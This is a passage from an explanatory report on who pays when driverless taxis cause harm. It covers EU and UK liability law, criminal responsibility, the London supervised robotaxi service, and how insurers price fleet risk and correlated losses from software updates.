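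Even a clear ruling would settle little about driverless taxis. The jury's main task was to divide blame between Tesla and a driver who had promised to watch the road. Nobody made that promise in the road worker's case, so the taxi company cannot pass two-thirds of the blame to a driver. The alleged faults also differ. The plaintiffs said Tesla had given McGee too much confidence in Autopilot and done too little to keep him attentive. A driverless taxi's passenger is not expected to pay attention, and the road worker never saw the advertising. Her complaint concerns the driving itself, which the maker of a Level 2 system can always argue was the human driver's responsibility.

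The appeal could still affect her. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument about non-standard features, a robotaxi company could argue that no rival's car recognised such signs either. A ruling on punitive damages could also change what companies expect to pay in Florida. But the court is applying Florida law, and courts in other states may rule differently.

### Europe's new product liability rules

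The EU has kept product claims and made them easier. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

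The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. The only exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. A company that builds driverless taxis for its own fleet counts as a manufacturer even if it never sells one.

Updates matter because the old rules assessed a product as it was when first sold, so a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a software update sent to cars that were already carrying passengers. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot use this defence for defects introduced by an update. It is also liable if the product becomes unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update.

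If the taxi in the invented case had entered service in Hamburg in 2027, the road worker would start with the photograph of the sign and her medical records. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical material in a form people can understand. This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit already have wide powers to demand each other's documents.

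The court must presume that the taxi was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the taxi breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because it is technically complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption, for example by arguing that the sign was illegible, but it would then have to produce the recordings to show this.

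These rules achieve much of what Widen and Koopman want, since the worker may never have to explain how the neural network works, but they leave more room for dispute. A court still has to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a driverless car, and the standard of a careful driver is only one it could choose. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The defence would probably fail here, because any driver knows what a closure sign means.

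Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the worker generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The worker would have to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive where they can. Taxis already in service before the deadline also stay under the old rules, although a substantial later update could count as putting a new product into service.

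The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own rules therefore still largely govern claims against companies that use AI systems they did not make, such as a bus company that buys driverless vehicles and runs them carelessly.

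### Criminal responsibility

Koopman and Widen imagine a man asleep in the reclined seat of his car, which the manufacturer has advertised as a place to nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the man. Koopman and Widen call the legal position in the United States unsettled. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that under German law, if a car with highly or fully automated functions has a driver, the driver is still responsible for damage.

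Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about vehicles authorised under it. The sleeper's car would have to either carry a user-in-charge who is fit to take over or be authorised to drive without one. A user-in-charge who was reading when the car entered a closed lane would not be guilty of an offence for how the car drove, unless he had failed to respond in time to a request to take over. This immunity doesn't determine who compensates the worker. A taxi passenger doesn't need the immunity because the law never treats her as the driver.

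This avoids repeating the outcome in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. But it may also mean that no one has committed a driving offence in a crash for which a careless human driver would have been prosecuted. The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, much as California's DMV can act on police notices, but neither is a criminal conviction.

Convicting a company is hard because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. English courts have traditionally looked for it in someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In the road worker's case, one engineer may have known that the training data contained few ramp signs, another that the simulator had none, and a third that a car had once missed one. The board approved the release without hearing from any of them. The engineers together knew enough to prevent the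 crash, but none of them did alone. American law holds companies liable for crimes that ordinary employees commit in the course of their work, but prosecutors must still usually find an employee with the required state of mind.

Criminal negligence doesn't require intent, but it generally requires a serious departure from reasonable care, proved beyond reasonable doubt. A company with safety committees and outside audits will rarely seem that careless. Britain's offence of corporate manslaughter lets prosecutors consider how senior managers organised the company's work as a whole, but it requires a death, so it wouldn't cover the worker's broken pelvis.

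The British offences of withholding safety information or giving false information are more practical because prosecutors can compare what the company told the government with its own records. Suppose the company had reported that its taxis recognised every kind of freeway closure and had left out three failures at ramp signs. That omission would be an offence even if nobody could say which engineer caused the crash, and the worker's serious injury could raise the penalty. Cruise similarly admitted filing a false report rather than driving dangerously.

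### Deterrence and the fear of lawsuits

Carmakers have long warned that liability could keep safer cars off the road. Marchant and Lindor (2012) argued that liability could limit autonomous vehicles even if they reduced accidents. *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) explains that this is because the manufacturer becomes a more likely target for liability claims after a crash than it was when a human drove.

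Suppose a carmaker's human-driven cars are in 100 injury crashes a year. The carmaker pays for one, which a defective part caused, and drivers' insurers pay for the rest. It then automates the driving, and the number of crashes falls to 20. If the carmaker has to pay for all of them, it pays for 20 crashes instead of one even though its cars are much safer, so a company that considered only its legal bills would keep selling the old model.

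However, somebody was already paying for the other 99 crashes. Buyers who no longer need to insure their own driving can afford to pay more for the car, and Abraham and Rabin expect the manufacturer to pass its costs on in the price. They also think driverless cars are too profitable for liability to deter development much, especially if the costs are predictable.

The argument for shielding companies is even weaker for robotaxis, because a taxi firm normally pays for its drivers' mistakes. A rule that made firms pay $100,000 for every injury crash, whoever caused it, would favour the safer technology, because a firm would pay about 7 cents a mile at Waymo's reported crash rate and about 38 cents at the human benchmark rate.

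Punitive damages are harder to predict. Business groups told the appeals court in Benavides that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake. The verdict did not stop Tesla from putting the Cybercab into production, but a start-up might not survive an award that size, and investors would know this before funding one.

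*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) mentions limits on damages as one way to reassure manufacturers. A limit on compensation would leave the most badly injured people to pay part of their own costs. The paper also cites Koopman's argument that clear federal duties of care would help the technology spread, because buyers would know when the manufacturer had to pay. Clear duties look like the better option, since they reduce uncertainty without reducing what a careless company owes. A limit on punitive damages is easier to defend, if it is high enough to punish a company that knowingly leaves a dangerous fault in its cars.

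Liability can deter only the harms people sue over. The road worker knows what hit her, but a patient whose ambulance was stuck behind a stopped robotaxi may never learn why it was late. His family would also have to prove that he would have recovered if it had come sooner. A company that worried only about lawsuits would therefore fix the closed-lane fault first, even if blocked ambulances did more harm.

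## How victims are compensated and the risk is insured

Someone injured by a driverless taxi needs money for treatment and lost wages long before a court can decide whether the software was defective. The official notes to Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 say that compulsory motor insurance has historically focused on compensating victims quickly and fairly. But this insurance normally pays when a driver was at fault, so the Act makes the insurer directly liable to the victim and leaves the argument about blame until later.

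### The insurer pays first

These rules took effect in England, Wales and Scotland on 21 April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. Suppose a driverless taxi in Leeds hits a road worker who has stepped outside the marked work area, causing her £300,000 in losses. Her claim under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has four steps.

1. She claims against the taxi's insurer. She must show that the taxi at least partly caused the accident while driving itself on a road or other public place, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
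2. The insurer checks that the Act applies. The taxi must have insurance and be on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.
3. The insurer reduces the payment if she was partly to blame. If her share is 20 percent, she receives £240,000.
4. Once a judgment, an arbitration or a binding agreement has fixed the amount, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to her, such as the software developer.

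In the last step the insurer, instead of the worker, has to prove the claim, usually by showing a defect under product liability law. If it spends £200,000 on experts and loses, she still keeps her £240,000. An insurer with 50 similar claims can also spread the cost of one investigation across them, which she could not. A company like Waymo both makes the software and runs the taxis, so its insurer may have nobody else to pursue. The company would then bear the loss through its premium.

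The Act covers death, injury and damage to other people's property, but not damage to the taxi itself or to goods it carries for payment. It limits payments for property damage but not for injuries. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself. An owner who switched the system on in fog, against the maker's instructions, might lose a claim for this reason.

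A policy can also exclude payment to an insured person who made software changes that the policy prohibited, or who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer still pays other victims, such as a cyclist hit by a car with outdated software, and can then recover the money from the owner if the policy allows it.

The rule on updates works for a private owner who ignores a notice for a month. It is harder to apply to a fleet, where an update can take days to reach every car, as Waymo's school-bus fix did. If a British operator's car crashed before an update reached it, the victim would be paid regardless, but the insurer could argue that the operator had failed to install a critical update. The operator could reply that it was installing the update as fast as it safely could.

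### London's taxis with safety drivers

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by Wayve's software. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible. Companies have been able to apply for a permit for driverless trials since 15 May, but nobody in London had completed the first stage when the service began. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

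It is disputed whether the 2018 Act covers these cars. Under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the safety driver appears to rule out strict liability, but that the answer depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not merely on someone being in the seat. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits*, states more firmly that vehicles are not "self-driving" in trials where the driver or operator keeps responsibility. London's trips run under the code of practice for such trials, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

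A victim's lawyer could reply that the test under the Act is whether the car needs monitoring, and that a car with good enough software doesn't need it even if the company pays someone to watch. This argument looks weak for the London rides. Ziady (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London this summer* that a Wayve executive said in June that supervised rides would help the company build its safety case for removing the drivers. That suggests Wayve was not yet ready to claim that its cars needed no monitoring.

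The Act also requires the vehicle to be on the government's list, which is a separate approval from a private hire licence. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) includes listing among the approvals that a pilot without a safety driver needs, and the government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* tells applicants to make the case for listing the vehicle.

If the Act doesn't apply, a victim has to prove that the safety driver was careless or that the product was defective. Carelessness would be fairly easy to prove if the driver was looking at a phone. But if the software swerved half a second before the impact, even an attentive driver couldn't correct it in time, and the victim would have only a product claim, which may cost more than she can afford. She could be worse off than if a listed car with nobody in the driver's seat had hit her. Victims would also have a strong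 reason to blame the safety driver, who could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace this definition with a simpler one, though the amendments are not yet in force. A vehicle will be driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged, and authorisation will replace the list. A car's log can show whether a feature was on, while experts could dispute for months whether a car needed monitoring. The law firm DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* therefore calls for clear, time-stamped data on whether the vehicle was in autonomous mode.

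The new definition won't help people hit by supervised cars like those in London, because the government cannot authorise a car that needs monitoring. Parliament could fix this by requiring the insurer to pay first in supervised trials too, whenever the software was driving.

Passengers may not know which rules apply to their ride. A commentary republished by Insurance Journal recommends that the app show them, before they book, who insures the vehicle, the software and the ride. This would help passengers but not pedestrians, who would not see the information.

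### The Swiss Re study

In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), published a joint study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared claims by other people for property damage and injury with claims against human-driven cars in the same areas. They then repeated the comparison with only the latest human-driven models, which have modern driver assistance.

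The number of claims and the percentage reductions come from Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The expected numbers below follow from those percentages.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from all human-driven cars | Expected from the latest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 75 | 64 |
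| Injury | 2 | 25 | 20 |

Waymo therefore had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Although Waymo had only two injury claims, chance cannot explain the whole difference. The 95 percent range for a count of two goes up to about 7.2, which is still 71 percent below the 25 expected from human drivers.

Claims differ from crash counts because an insurer investigates who was responsible, so a Waymo that another driver hits from behind would usually add nothing to Waymo's total claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) presents the result as evidence that the company was not responsible for the vast majority of its collisions. Injured people can make claims long after a crash, so the number of claims may rise.

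The study is now mainly of historical interest. Waymo, which helped write it, has since driven more than ten times as far, and the study predates the faults with school buses and closed freeway lanes. But Jang used it in June 2026 for Waymo's rate of liability claims, which suggests that no newer published count had replaced it.

### Pricing a system with little history

An insurer has to set a premium before it knows what a new fleet will cost. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, combine the fleet's own record with a prior rate, usually the average for similar risks:

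premium = *Z* × own experience + (1 − *Z*) × prior rate.

The credibility weight, *Z*, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose taxis with human drivers cost an insurer 4 cents a mile in claims, and a new driverless fleet costs 1 cent a mile in its first year. If *Z* is 0.3, the premium before expenses and profit is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 cents a mile. The fleet gets limited credit for its good first year because it may have been lucky.

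*Z* grows with the number of miles driven, *m*. The standard formula is *Z* = *m* / (*m* + *K*), where *K* depends on how much results vary by chance compared with how much the risks really differ. If cities differ greatly and chance plays a small part, *K* is small and a city's own record soon counts for more than the average.

Jang applied this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026. The prior rate was the average for the four cities, 5.59 crashes per million miles.

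| City | Million miles | Own crashes per million miles | *Z* | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. Even in Phoenix, Waymo had not driven far enough for the city's own record to get a weight of one half, and a city would need about 500 million miles to reach a *Z* of 0.9. Austin's crash rate was more than three times Phoenix's, but the formula treats most of the excess as possible bad luck. Jang estimated each city's mileage from Waymo's published totals. The table illustrates how the weights work but can't be used to set premiums, because companies must report many crashes that never lead to a liability claim. Waymo's rate of reported crashes is about 13 times its rate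 of claims in the Swiss Re study.

### A new city

When the service moves to a city where it has never driven, *m* is zero, so *Z* is zero and the standard formula would charge the same average rate in Boston as in Denver. Jang proposes giving more weight to the records of cities with similar roads. A small neural network compares cities by their street layout, junctions, pedestrians and past crashes. By this measure, Boston is most similar to San Francisco, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, and Denver is most similar to Austin. San Francisco's record would therefore count for more in setting Boston's premium.

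The idea is sensible, but the forecasts look too low. Jang's middle estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, about a sixth of San Francisco's actual rate, probably because the published formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In Jang's fitted model, the version in use during nearly all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise Boston's estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. An insurer that used 1.18 could collect only about a sixth of the premiums it needed.

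Jang also left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Using the similarity scores worked no better than treating all cities alike. A simulation suggested that a reliable test would need about 12 cities, so the method remains unproven.

New software creates the same difficulty as a new city. Jang describes each release as a sudden change in the insured risk, but about 99 percent of the crashes in the public data have the same version label, so an insurer cannot use that data to tell one update from the next. The insurer would need the company's records of miles and claims for each release.

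### One fault, many claims

Motor insurance works because crashes are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 human-driven cars, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a £50,000 claim. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, give or take about 10, so a year with 130 would be very bad.

Now suppose it covers 10,000 driverless cars that all run the same software. In a normal year they cause only 20 claims, but once every 50 years on average, a faulty update causes another 500 before the company stops the cars.

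| | Human-driven | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 100 | 30 |
| Average cost | £5 million | £1.5 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | 130 | 520 |
| Cost in a very bad year | £6.5 million | £26 million |

The driverless fleet is much safer on average, yet the insurer must hold four times as much money to be sure of paying everyone. Covering more cars with the same software doesn't help, because doubling the fleet would also double the claims from the faulty update.

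A record without the faulty update can also mislead the insurer. There is a 90 percent chance that five years will pass without it, and the insurer would then see 20 claims a year instead of the true average of 30. *Z* would still rise with every mile, giving more weight to the wrong figure, because a hundred million miles on one release may provide plenty of evidence about ordinary crashes but only one chance to see a bad update.

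The insurer should therefore charge separately for shared faults and base that charge on how the company releases software. If the company in the example installed each update on 500 cars first and found the fault there, the fault would cause about 25 extra claims instead of 500. A lower premium for gradual releases would reward the company for limiting the damage.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents came in clusters like this but caused no injuries. A similar fault that hurt people could also lead to a dispute over how many accidents had occurred. Britain's 2018 Act limits property payments for "any one accident", and counts "causally related accidents" as one. The second phrase most naturally describes a pile-up, but an insurer facing hundreds of property claims from one update might argue that a single limit applies because they all had the same cause.

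### Who should carry the largest losses

A company can insure itself by setting aside money for claims. It then bears the full cost of a bad update, so it has a strong reason to avoid one. A large parent company could easily pay £26 million. A start-up might not be able to, because the fault that produces the claims could also make it lose its permits, as happened to Cruise, and with them its taxi income. Self-insurance is therefore safe for victims only if the company must keep the money where its other creditors cannot reach it. In Britain, self-insurance cannot replace a policy for a private fleet, because the 2018 Act's rule depends on the vehicle having insurance.

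Higher compulsory cover helps where the legal minimum is less than a badly injured person needs. It would add little for injuries under the British Act, which doesn't cap compensation for them. It also does little about a fault shared by many vehicles if the minimum applies to each crash. In the example, a £5 million minimum would cover each £50,000 claim but would not ensure that the insurer had £26 million to pay them all. A minimum for the whole fleet would address this, though small companies may struggle to buy it while insurers are unsure what to charge. In 2025 an executive told Insurance Times that insurers could not fully work out how cover for self-driving vehicles would operate until there was detailed legislation.

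Many companies pay into a pooled fund, which victims can draw on when other money runs out. In 2016 members of the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance together with such a fund, according to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018). The fund Abraham and Rabin propose for the United States would go further by replacing most lawsuits. A pool works best when its members use different software, because a bad update at one company then leaves the others able to pay. If one company has most of the cars, the rest mainly pay for its mistakes. Each company's contribution should depend on how many of its cars receive the same update at once, as well as on past claims, because a company can have an excellent record until its first bad update.

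The options work better together. In the £26 million year, the company could pay the first £5 million, its insurers the next £15 million and a fund the last £6 million. The company would still lose enough to have a reason to test its updates, and the fund would pay only in the rare years when losses exceeded £20 million or when the company or an insurer had failed.
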